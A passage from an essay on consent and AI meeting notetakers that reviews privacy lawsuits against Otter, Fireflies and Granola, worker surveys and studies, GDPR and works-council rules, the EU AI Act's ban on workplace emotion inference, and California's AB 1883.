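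Other plaintiffs accuse Otter of taking voiceprints in Illinois without written consent. MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Otter had recorded sensitive meetings even after participants tried to disable the notetaker. If that is true, objecting had little effect in those meetings.

Otter denies the allegations. It argued that it only provides a service for the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims under the federal, California and Illinois laws to go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she rejected the first defence at this stage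 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter keeps conversations and uses them for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models.

Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had illegally accessed people's computers but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to O'Connell, Lee let the invasion-of-privacy claim continue only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. It was not enough that others had called their conversations "sensitive". This could be a problem for people who object to the recording of ordinary team meetings, since most of what a team says about deadlines and suppliers is not obviously intimate.

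The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and asked whether they would add up to a legal claim. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove what Otter did, so Clifford Chance overstates the ruling when it describes the court as having held that Otter was an eavesdropper.

The federal claim is probably the most vulnerable, because the account holder consented. To get round this, the plaintiffs rely on the exception for crimes and torts. They argue that Otter intercepted conversations to take people's words and train its models on them for profit, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. Lee found this plausible, but courts disagree about the exception. In March 2026, a federal court in Washington state ruled that it applies only if a party to the conversation intercepted it specifically to commit a separate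 wrong, as Inside Class Actions reported that month. If higher courts adopt that reading, one user's consent will often be enough under federal law, and everyone else in the meeting will depend on their state's law.

In November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting hosted by an Illinois organisation, and another participant turned Fireflies on. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), she alleges that the software analysed her voice to distinguish her from the other speakers, although she had no account and had signed nothing. She accepts that Fireflies can notify participants that it is present, but alleges that it never discloses that it is collecting their voiceprints. Top Class Actions (2026) reported in March that Ethan Fricker had filed a similar suit in Illinois. A further suit is pending in California.

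Granola is a harder case for anyone who relies on notice. It captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, without sending a visible bot to the meeting. Tarra Chamberlain, who sued in July 2026, quotes its website as telling customers, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Users can post a message in the chat or put a marker on their video, but both options are off by default. According to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*, the company argues that visible bots change how people behave on a call. That may well be true, but it is an odd reason to hide the recording, because people who would speak differently if they knew about it are the ones most likely to refuse.

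Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) argues that Granola could still lose even if Otter wins, because Otter at least shows people that it is present. Chamberlain's federal claim has the same one-party consent problem as the claim against Otter, and because she lives in Florida, it could be harder for her to represent people nationwide under California law.

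*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, October 2026) compares the Granola suit with two others. In one, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a SoundHound voice agent. She heard that the call would be recorded, but she alleges that nobody told her an outside AI company would receive it and use it to improve its models. Her complaint about what the notice left out is relevant to a pop-up that mentions recording but not scoring.

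The other suit concerns Google, which allegedly turned on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' knowledge or consent. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. They also could not seek an order against the features, because they could switch them off in their settings, which someone on another person's call cannot do.

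Brewer and Cruz complain that Otter and Fireflies asked the wrong person for agreement, or asked nobody. They do not ask the courts to treat agreement as worthless. Brewer's proposed class leaves out Otter's account holders and the hosts who authorised the notetaker, and Cruz's leaves out anyone who had accepted Fireflies' terms before it collected their data. Even if both win, the result may do little for an employee whose company told them to open an account and click "I agree".

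### How often people are asked

If notice and agreement are enough, people have to get them. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* presents an online survey of 500 employed US adults, carried out on 8 July 2026. Kolmogorov Law, a law firm, commissioned the survey and produced the article, and a law firm may benefit if companies worry about being sued. Of the 500, 167 said that an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings. These were their answers about permission:

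| Did anyone ask permission first? | Share of the 167 |
|---|---|
| Always | 34.7% |
| Sometimes | 36.5% |
| Never; they just saw the bot appear | 25.1% |
| They found out only afterwards | 3.6% |

The margin of error for this group is about 7.6 percentage points, so the share who were always asked could plausibly be from 27% to 42%, which is under half even at the top of the range. For the full sample, the margin is about 4.4 points. These margins don't cover memory errors or differences between people who answer online surveys and other workers.

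The figures are worse for agreement than for notice. People who saw the bot appear did receive a kind of notice and could have spoken up, as a defender of this view could fairly say, but a bot in the list of attendees is easy to miss. Another 22.4% of the full sample could not say whether a notetaker had ever been in their meetings, and 18.8% had discovered that someone had recorded or transcribed a meeting or call without their knowledge, with or without AI.

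Many workers also don't know that they may have a right to refuse. Only 35% of those surveyed already knew that some states require everyone's consent, and 41.8% had no idea that recording laws applied to work meetings. But they are not indifferent, since only 14.2% said they would do nothing if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent.

### What an opt-in prompt can fix

Critics object that staying in a call is not the same as agreeing to be recorded. People stay because they need to be in the meeting, because they haven't noticed the bot, or because they assume someone else has checked. The survey makes this objection hard to dismiss, but a good reply is to stop treating silence as agreement.

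Before recording anything, the software could show each person a prompt that names the supplier, lists what the software will produce and states how long the data will be kept. Recording would stay off until everyone had agreed. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) similarly advises suppliers whose products depend on other people's consent to obtain it directly or make the product unusable without it. Like Dr Lind's notice, the prompt could ask about recording and scoring separately, and it could add a question about training AI models.

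This would deal with most of what Brewer, Cruz and Chamberlain complain about. But it would not reach everyone, because a prompt appears on a screen, and four people around a conference-room microphone may share one. Whoever clicks yes answers for all four. Similarly, someone who joins on a laptop and lets a colleague listen in answers for that colleague.

Repeated prompts are another difficulty. Someone with 15 meetings a week would see roughly 700 prompts a year. Most of the Monash students had not finished reading a single explanatory statement, so it seems optimistic to expect office workers to read hundreds of prompts. Standing consent for a regular meeting would reduce the prompts, but it would bring back the problem of agreeing in January to a conversation in November.

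People may also find it hard to judge the risks. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers from meetings because the transcripts preserve jokes, offhand remarks and statements that the speaker quickly corrected, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see them. If companies' own lawyers are only now dealing with this risk, an employee is unlikely to weigh it in the few seconds before a meeting starts.

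Granola lets users opt out of AI training, but only from that point on. According to Chamberlain's suit, its privacy policy says that removing someone's data from a model would mean rebuilding the model. Consent to training is therefore close to permanent, which is a good reason to leave the consent box unticked by default.

A consent prompt records who clicked yes, but not why. An employee may have agreed because she wanted the transcript, or because her manager was on the call, waiting to start.

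## The case that employees cannot freely refuse

When an employee clicks to accept being recorded, the click doesn't show whether she agreed freely or felt unable to refuse. Critics of notice and agreement think this doubt comes with employment itself, because an employer controls pay, promotion and whether the person keeps the job. Agreement can justify recording someone only if they could have declined, and an employee may agree only because she depends on her employer.

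Employees can feel pressure to consent even when nobody threatens them. Suppose Chloe declines to have her meetings scored two months before her manager, Ana, writes her annual review, and Ana doesn't mind. If Chloe then gets a middling rating, she cannot know whether her refusal played a part, and Ana cannot prove that it didn't. Chloe can foresee this when the consent prompt appears, so it is safer for her to agree.

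A high agreement rate is weak evidence that employees agreed freely. Suppose a company asks 100 employees for consent. Sixty are happy to be scored and 40 are not, but 36 of those 40 say yes anyway. The company sees 96% agreement, although more than a third of the people who agreed (36 of 96) would rather have refused. It would see the same rate if 96 employees were happy to be scored and the other four refused. A clearer prompt would tell employees more about the software, but it would not make them less dependent on their employer.

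Some employees who dislike monitoring resist it without refusing it. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance, written between 2019 and 2022, and interviewed ten employees and managers. Workers complained to one another, used technical tricks to confuse the software, deliberately slowed down or quit. People who felt able to refuse monitoring would have less need for such tricks. The sample leans towards the discontented (70 of the posts came from a forum called r/antiwork), so it cannot show how common these reactions are.

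### Fifteen people and an invented app

Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, discussed this problem with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. The participants included software developers, researchers and a union organiser. The researchers held six focus groups of about 90 minutes each, although late rescheduling left one group with a single member.

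Participants discussed Amellio, an app the researchers invented. It collects data from an employee's work computer and a wearable sensor, and gives the employee insights into their wellbeing. Employees don't have to use it, but managers encourage them to. The researchers asked whether agreement to use Amellio could meet five criteria that Planned Parenthood, a US sexual-health organisation, uses for sexual consent. They also showed participants three possible remedies: a better consent screen, a meeting with the employee's manager and an Amellio developer, and a law on employees' health data.

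| Consent should be | What got in the way | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The employer controls people's livelihoods, and work carries an expectation of saying yes | Opting in, no penalty for refusing, and managers not knowing who signed up |
| Reversible | The software collects data in the background and rarely invites people to reconsider | Regular reminders to review the choice, and deletion on leaving the job |
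| Informed | Employees don't know who sees the data or how well the software works | Evidence that it works, a list of who has access, and time to ask questions |
| Enthusiastic | People accept a trade-off to get something they want | Benefits that match what they give up |
| Specific | The app asks for everything or nothing | A separate choice for each function |

Some of the obstacles concern the technology, and better design could remove some of these but not all. One participant with a background in AI did not believe software could infer emotions from faces, and another, who is neurodivergent, said such tools often fail for people like them. A participant who had built sensing systems pointed out that you can't get an analysis of your sleep without handing over your sleep data.

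The obstacles that come from the employer's power are harder to remove. Participants noted that employers own the devices and treat the data as theirs, and that many Americans get their health insurance through their job. They also distrusted employers' motives, since an employer may promote wellbeing to cut healthcare costs or raise output. The researchers had offered a meeting with the manager as a remedy, but one participant saw this as "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another would not raise any concern that might reveal to a manager that they were autistic. Participants suggested sending several employees to the meeting together, or replacing the manager with a mentor who supervises none of them.

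The participants disagreed on some points. One thought it coercive to approach individuals but acceptable to offer the app to all staff. A former charity director could imagine a well-meaning employer using it properly, but another participant replied that such an employer could give each person $500 for health technology and never learn what they bought. Some wanted tougher laws, while others doubted that companies would obey them. Several questioned whether consent needs to be enthusiastic. Their doubt seems right for meeting software, because few people are enthusiastic about any tool they use at work.

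Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that consent at work also requires accountability and some return for the employee, and they leave open whether meaningful consent to such technology is possible. With only fifteen participants, the study cannot show how many employees feel pressured to agree. All those who gave their race were white or Asian, and the participants were highly educated, with expertise in software, privacy or AI. They heard the five criteria before they saw Amellio, which probably led them to look for ways it fell short. Amellio was also imaginary and vaguely described, which invites suspicion, and it collects much more than a meeting transcript. But the participants were better equipped than most people to question an employer's software, and they still expected to find it hard.

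### How European law reaches a similar result

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a separate version in the UK, requires a lawful ground for recording or scoring anyone, and consent is one of the six available. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, calls relying on consent at work "problematic" in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), because employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing or suffering some harm. The earlier *Opinion on data processing at work*, from the board's predecessor, WP29, likewise describes employees as "seldom in a position" to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely.

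The EDPB accepts employees' consent in exceptional cases, where neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse consequence. In its example, a film crew wants to work in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until the crew leaves. The board takes a similar view of a public school that asks students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, provided that refusing does not disadvantage them.

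Scoring a team meeting differs from filming an office because a sentiment score describes someone at work and may reach the person who appraises them, whereas the film has nothing to do with how well anyone works. Employees who don't want to be filmed can also be given an equivalent desk elsewhere, but an employee who stays away from a team meeting to avoid being scored misses the meeting.

An organiser who relies on consent cannot infer it from an employee staying on the call. Covington's *Voice transcription* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator, in guidance published in January and April 2026, wants separate consent for each recorded session and does not accept a general notice that joining implies consent. German criminal law is more lenient. SKW Schwarz's *Transcription of Video Conferences* (2026) explains that, for the offence of recording private speech without authority, people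 who knowingly take part after clear notice have agreed to the recording. If an employee says nothing, the organiser can therefore be protected from prosecution but still lack her consent to the use of her data.

Most of the other five legal grounds are little help to a private company. Protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task rarely apply to a weekly team meeting. SKW Schwarz notes that an employment contract seldom makes a transcript necessary. *Kurzpapier 4 Gesprächstranskription* (2026), from the German data protection association GDD, finds that companies generally have no legal duty to transcribe conversations.

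That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the employer to have a legitimate interest, to need the data to pursue it, and not to override the stronger interests of the people concerned. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024) adds that the board expects the interest to be lawful, precisely stated and present, so a vague hope that the data will be useful one day doesn't qualify. Mondaq's *When can an employer record conversations with its employee* describes a Danish case in which the regulator severely criticised an employer for recording talks with employees, and found that gathering evidence for a merely possible dispute was not a legitimate interest.

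Regulators disagree about how far legitimate interests can justify recording and transcription. The Bavarian regulator, BayLDA, accepts in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, that long or complex meetings, international teams and accessibility can justify transcription, but it does not accept leaving transcription on for every meeting. It also tells companies to examine any further analysis functions critically and switch them off where necessary. According to SKW Schwarz, Saxony's regulator generally rejects legitimate interests as a ground for recording calls.

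### One employer's request

Suppose Ana's company in Munich wants to show her a sentiment score for each person in her team's weekly meeting, so that she notices early when the team is under strain. The software analyses only the transcript, so the EU's ban on emotion inference does not apply.

The company first considers asking for consent. Ana writes the team's appraisals, so the company would have to keep her from learning who had refused. If even one person refused, it would also have to leave the whole meeting unscored, because leaving out only that person's score would identify them. These rules would make refusing much safer, but they would also let any one of the four stop the project without explaining why. A company that strongly wanted the scores would probably look for another legal ground.

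The company turns to legitimate interests as its legal basis. Noticing strain early is a lawful and fairly precise aim, so the request passes the first test. It is harder to show that the analysis is necessary. Ana could ask her team how they are coping, or the company could send a short anonymous survey, and both would reveal less about each person. The company would have to explain what Ana could learn from a sentiment score that she could not learn in these ways. In the invented meeting, the analysis gave Chloe the lowest score for warning about a supplier, which does not show whether she was under strain.

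Even if the company could show a need, it would have to weigh its interest against the team's. Chloe has an interest in raising problems without lowering a figure that her manager sees, and she had no reason to expect such a figure when she took the job. The company gains an uncertain early warning. On these facts the request should fail the third test as well as the second, mainly because of the individual figures.

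The company could instead produce one monthly score for the whole team, visible only to its members. This would do much less harm, but the four members can ask one another how they are getting on. A firm with 40 remote teams would have a better argument for scoring, because its managers can't talk to everyone, though it would still need to explain why a survey wouldn't be enough. If Dev were hard of hearing, the company could turn on live captions and keep no transcript. The Bavarian regulator favours this kind of use, which involves no scoring.

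### What happens to an objection in the NHS

NHS England, which oversees England's health service, applies the same reasoning to ordinary recordings. It tells staff in its *FAQs on recording MS Teams meetings* that consent is "not appropriate" because of the imbalance of power between the organisation and its employees. The organiser should tell people about the recording and its purpose, and may ask whether anyone objects. The lawful ground for recording is whichever one would cover an equivalent written record.

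An organiser can overrule an objection but should explain why. If the organisation relied on consent instead, it could not overrule anyone and would have to delete the recording if somebody withdrew consent. A nurse who does not want to be recorded may therefore have less power under this guidance than if her employer had asked for her consent and honoured her answer.

NHS England softens this by suggesting that people who object could take part through the chat or with their camera off. It also advises caution with one-to-one meetings, where recording may make people uncomfortable and less open, and says that a recording made for a minute-taker can be deleted as soon as the minutes are ready. Access settings matter too, because the wrong ones might let anyone in the country with an NHS email account open the file. These arrangements are sensible for a recording, but they would do little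 for someone who objected to a sentiment score, since software can score a chat message as easily as speech and doesn't need video of anyone's face.

### Refusing together

Employees might be able to refuse as a group when one employee cannot safely refuse alone. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the law gives it a say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council can turn a proposal down without revealing which employees disliked it, and German law makes its members hard to dismiss. A trade union can bargain in a similar way where it has enough members.

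GDD's *KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026) contains a model agreement between a company and its works council. The agreement replaces individual consent for the employees it covers, though outside guests still have to opt in. The company may transcribe meetings for accessibility or to document technical details accurately, but not merely for convenience. It may not use transcripts to monitor performance or justify a formal warning, and it may not analyse anyone's mood, emotions, stress or personality. It may not use a product if it can't switch those analysis functions off. Anyone in a meeting can stop the transcription without giving a reason, and the company may not penalise them for it.

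This is a template, so it shows what a council could ask for, not what councils usually get. Councils also cannot insist on all of it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*, their right to a say does not cover data protection in general, and employers need not negotiate the details of data protection with them.

European law also limits what employers and employees can agree. The GDPR lets countries set more specific rules for employees' data, by law or by collective agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled on both. CJEU's *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education* (2023) summarises a case from the German state of Hesse, which let pupils follow lessons by video during the pandemic. Hesse asked pupils or their parents for consent, but not the teachers, and the teachers' staff committee sued.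 The court ruled that special rules for employees must contain specific safeguards for their dignity and interests, but it did not give teachers a right to refuse. A German court would have to check whether Hesse's rules contained such safeguards or whether another lawful ground covered the lessons.

The second case, the CJEU's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), began with a works agreement on the personnel software Workday. CMS's *European Court of Justice* explains that German labour courts had largely given employers and works councils some leeway in such agreements. The CJEU removed that leeway. LexBlog reports that a works agreement must respect the GDPR's general principles and lawful grounds, and that judges can review it in full. According to a CJEU summary, Germany's Federal Labour Court then awarded the employee €200 for the transfer of personal data to test the software. Employees can therefore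 challenge an agreement that their own representatives signed, although few would go to court for such a small award.

Many employees have no one to bargain for them. For companies without a works council, GDD provides a policy with much the same protections, but the employer adopts it alone and could presumably rewrite it without employees' agreement. Most private-sector workers in the United States have no union either. The union organiser in one of Chowdhary's focus groups said the National Labor Relations Board, which handles complaints of unfair labour practices, is slow and that companies risk little by breaking the law.

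### The social contract view

Cardon and colleagues propose a social contract, in which employers work out the rules with their staff. On this view, what counts as private depends on a group's norms, and an employer has a duty to develop those norms with the people they affect. Unlike under the control view, people who share information or click "I agree" still have a say over what happens next.

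They based the proposal on interviews with 24 Americans, 15 Chinese and 11 Germans in May and June 2020. Each person watched a five-minute video that showed software for taking notes and analysing team dynamics, then talked for 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers identified five tensions that company rules would have to settle:

- Whether the software would help or disrupt relationships. One German manager would have found the data interesting but did not want it, because it would damage a company culture based on trust.
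- Privacy against transparency. A Chinese interviewee feared that people would lose "even the one minute of privacy they had left", while some Americans would accept analysis if the company was open about it and they benefited.
- Employee control against management control. Interviewees overwhelmingly wanted people to opt in, but they disagreed about who should control a recording once it existed.
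- Learning against evaluation. Most were more comfortable with tools that only helped people learn, and many saw evaluation as a breach of trust.
- Trust in AI against trust in people. A German who had competed with three colleagues for leadership roles thought software would have judged them more fairly than human resources did. A Chinese manager worried that it would mark down quiet employees who worked hard.

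Most interviewees favoured giving employees more of a say, some through task forces or committees. German and Chinese interviewees were much more likely to want legislators, regulators or workers' groups to manage the process. Americans were split, and many effectively held the access or control view. The Americans had used such tools more, and the researchers suggest that this familiarity may explain part of the difference.

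The interviews are better evidence of what people would argue about than of how to settle those arguments. The sample was not representative, and some interviewees were imagining tools they had never used at work. In *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, a later version of the study, Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023) compare the social contract with three alternatives, which they call surveillance, benevolent control and meritocratic. They suggest that the social contract could give employees more control and a greater sense of safety, but did not test this in a company.

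The proposal also lacks the legal power that a works council has. If an employer appoints a task force and can ignore its advice, the members are in much the same position as Chloe when she sees the prompt. They can speak more freely as a group, but they have no power to stop the employer.

### Who loses the power to choose

Defenders of individual consent fairly object that this argument treats employees as unable to decide for themselves. Chloe agreed to her job, salary and working hours while depending on an employer for an income, and nobody thinks that agreement was worthless. Some employees are also less dependent than others. An engineer with two job offers can refuse sentiment analysis more easily than someone on probation.

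Critics can accept that employees are capable of choosing and still argue that the employer has poor evidence of what they chose, and that the employer created the conditions that make the evidence poor. Employment law treats job contracts in a similar way. People can agree to a contract, but the law still sets minimum wages and maximum hours because agreement alone protects workers badly. This argument supports limits on what an employer may ask for, but still allows consent where the employer can show that refusing is safe.

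An employee may lose power when her employer stops asking for consent. Employees who consent can later withdraw it, and regulators enforce that right strictly. In one case in BayLDA's report, an insurer had kept a man's health data after he withdrew his consent. The regulator made the insurer delete the data and would not let it switch to another lawful ground, even though it suspected fraud. If an employer relies on legitimate interests instead, an employee can only object, and the employer may be able to show compelling reasons to carry on, much as an NHS meeting organiser can overrule a colleague's objection.

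An employer can avoid this by relying on legitimate interests and still promising to honour every refusal, as the German model agreement does. The employer then has to justify the recording even if nobody objects, and each employee keeps a veto. But Chloe would still have to use her veto in front of Ana, so limits that apply without anyone having to speak up probably protect her better than a right to object.

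Collective agreements can also bind people who disagree with the majority. A works council might accept scoring in return for an extra day's holiday, and employees who objected would still be scored. An individual veto and the right to challenge the agreement in court both reduce this risk. But a veto only helps people who want less scoring than the majority has accepted. If Ana's company signed the model agreement, Chloe would never have to refuse a sentiment score, but Dev could not have one, even though he might have liked to see how he came across in meetings.

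## The case for banning emotion inference at work and in education

A ban would go further than any veto. It could stop Dev's employer from showing him how he comes across even if all three of his colleagues agreed. Supporters accept that drawback because they think employers and teachers should not infer some things about people, even with their signed consent.

US law already has a similar ban on lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from even asking staff to take a lie-detector test, and it counts a voice stress analyser as a lie detector when someone uses it to judge honesty. Employees cannot waive this protection, except to settle a legal claim.

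### Why agreement might not be enough

People in a meeting decide how much of what they feel to show. Chloe may be worried about her job but still warn about the supplier calmly, because she would rather her colleagues didn't know. Software that reports her as anxious overrides that decision even if it is right, and arguably more so, since an accurate reading exposes more than a wrong one. In *AB 1883* (2026), its analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection starts from the view that nobody should have to give up their privacy for a job.

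The unequal relationship with a manager or teacher makes consent doubtful, and one person's agreement can also expose someone else. Suppose a voice tool would rate the calmness of ten employees from 1 to 10. Each has a different score, knows it, and can choose whether to share it. If nobody shares, the manager assumes that everyone is average, at 5.5, so the five people who score 6 or more gain by sharing. The manager then assumes that the other five average 3, so the people with 4 and 5 share too. The remaining three average 2, so the person with 3 shares, and then the person with 2. The manager can now work out the lowest score, although that employee never shared it. Real employees are less calculating and rarely know their scores in advance, but a refusal can still become informative when enough colleagues agree. A ban prevents this because nobody can volunteer.

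Supporters also worry that errors will harm some people more than others. The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans most emotion inference at work and in education. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* points to two concerns in the law's preamble: the technology has limited reliability, and people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. An employee misquoted in a transcript can play back the audio, but one whom software labels hostile has only her own word to offer against it. Someone with a secure job can dismiss the label, while someone on probation may not be able to. Wrong labels are also more likely for people whose faces or voices differ from those the software learned from.

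A more accurate tool would weaken the argument that emotion inference makes errors but strengthen the argument that it invades privacy. The case for a ban therefore does not depend on the technology being inaccurate, although people who support a ban mainly for that reason should be willing to reconsider if accuracy improves.

### What workers and students think

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 adult workers in the United States for *Emotion AI at Work*. The participants saw emotion inference as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers also found that workers might keep their real emotions private by displaying the ones their employer wanted. *Emotion AI at Work* proposes an individual right to emotional privacy, at work and elsewhere.

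Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked a larger group for *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*. They analysed written answers from 395 US adults about the benefits and risks of having an employer use such technology on them. Of these, 289 belonged to a sample meant to represent the population. The other 106 came from an extra sample of people of colour, trans and non-binary people, and people with mental illness. Some participants hoped for support with their wellbeing or less biased decisions, but risks dominated the answers. Andalibi, who worked on both studies, gives some figures in *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024):

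| What participants wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| They had concerns about privacy | 51% |
| Employers might accept wrong inferences at face value | 36% |
| Employers might use inferences to make unjust decisions about jobs | 33% |
| They saw or expected no benefit to themselves | 32% |

Participants answered in their own words, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. But many were imagining a technology they had never encountered at work, and the extra sample was deliberately chosen to include people with more to fear. Someone who dislikes a tool also may not want to make it illegal for colleagues who would use it. The finding more useful to supporters of a ban is that participants expected some harms that better accuracy would not remove, such as the strain of knowing that software is analysing them.

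There is less evidence about students, but the anxiety that cameras raised in Han and colleagues' survey points the same way.

### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for people who consent. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and Pingen (2025) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

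The Commission's guidelines, published two days after the ban took effect, don't bind courts but show how the Commission reads the law. The ban is limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there, so a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in customers but not in employees.

The guidelines define emotions broadly, and an employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, and neither does an obvious expression, as long as the software infers no emotion from it. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not infer from the smiles that the newsreaders are happy.

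The Commission's guidelines include an example that closely resembles a scored team meeting, in which software tracks a hybrid team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from voices and images on video calls. The Commission considers this prohibited, even though the purpose is typically to build social awareness and prevent conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* interprets the definition of emotion recognition as covering individuals but not groups. But software would normally have to infer each speaker's emotions before it could average them, so reporting only a team score probably doesn't make the practice legal.

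In education, the ban covers applicants and students of any age, online or in person. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use the same camera to detect anxiety or infer how interested students are. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

The exceptions are narrow:

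- Medical use can include helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. Therapeutic tools must be certified medical devices. Detecting burnout or depression at work does not qualify, and neither does monitoring wellbeing or general stress.
- Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if a lapse would create a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess that person's performance.

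In both cases the employer must show an objective need and check whether something less intrusive would work.

The Commission also allows emotion recognition for training, which the Act doesn't mention. A call centre may use it on staff for personal training, provided that the results never reach human resources or affect appraisal, promotion or the working relationship. Students may use it in role-play, for example when training as actors or teachers, if it cannot affect their marks. This allowance is sensible, but training is neither a medical nor a safety reason, and a court might decide that the Act doesn't permit it.

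### Why scoring words falls outside the ban

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as limited to emotions inferred from it. It bases this on the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers inferences from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It concludes that the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text, for example to determine the tone of an article. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that the ban therefore covers inferences from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes but not from the words they type.

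A meeting transcript is a slightly harder case than an article because it starts as a recording of voices. But if the software scores only the words, how Chloe sounded doesn't affect the result, so her score of -0.67 almost certainly falls outside the ban. The ban would apply if the software also used the pitch of her voice to infer that she was upset. Likewise, Read AI's "verbal cues only" scores for EU meetings would be outside the ban if they used words alone, but not if pitch or volume contributed to a judgement about emotion.

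The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The answer probably depends on what the employer and the supplier have each done. An employer who switches the feature on and looks at the results is using AI to infer emotions, and it would be odd if also getting a transcript made that legal. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the feature runs by default and nobody opens the results. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that suppliers may breach the ban just by selling technology that can infer emotions.

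The ban could also be considerably narrower, depending on how courts define biometric data. Under the GDPR, data counts as biometric only if it can identify someone, while the AI Act's definition has no such condition. The Commission applies the wider definition, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the narrower meaning, the ban might not cover a system that detected tension in a voice but couldn't identify the speaker.

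### Enforcement and amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this ban as it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also postponed the duties on many high-risk systems, including AI used in employment and education, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Text-scoring software that evaluates employees can count as high-risk even if it falls outside the ban, and when it does, employees will wait longer for the protections those duties provide.

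National authorities enforce the ban, but there has been little visible enforcement so far. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, written 14 months after the ban began, criticises suppliers for still selling emotion tools for the workplace and expects the first major case later in 2026. In September, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

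The clearest precedent for the ban is a 2022 decision by Hungary's data protection authority. The authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees on calls, and ordered the bank to stop. It wanted employees' interests weighed separately because of their subordinate position, which is much the same reasoning as in the AI Act.

The EU may extend its rules to workers' brain data. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaked drafts of a Quality Jobs Act would stop employers from using AI on this data, except to monitor fatigue and safety.

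### California's law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

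A surveillance tool is anything that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person directly observing them. A notetaker fits this definition. Employers include cities, school districts and public universities, but the law protects only employees. A Californian university therefore could not use the software to infer a lecturer's emotions, but this law would not protect students in the same room unless they also worked there.

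The law probably covers emotion inferred from words, because it applies to communications and does not require the inference to come from a face or voice. An employer could cite the California Legislature's analysis of the May 2026 version, which described emotion recognition technology as using biometric data. But that passage gave examples of tools the bill would regulate, and legislators did not write a limit to biometric data into the law.

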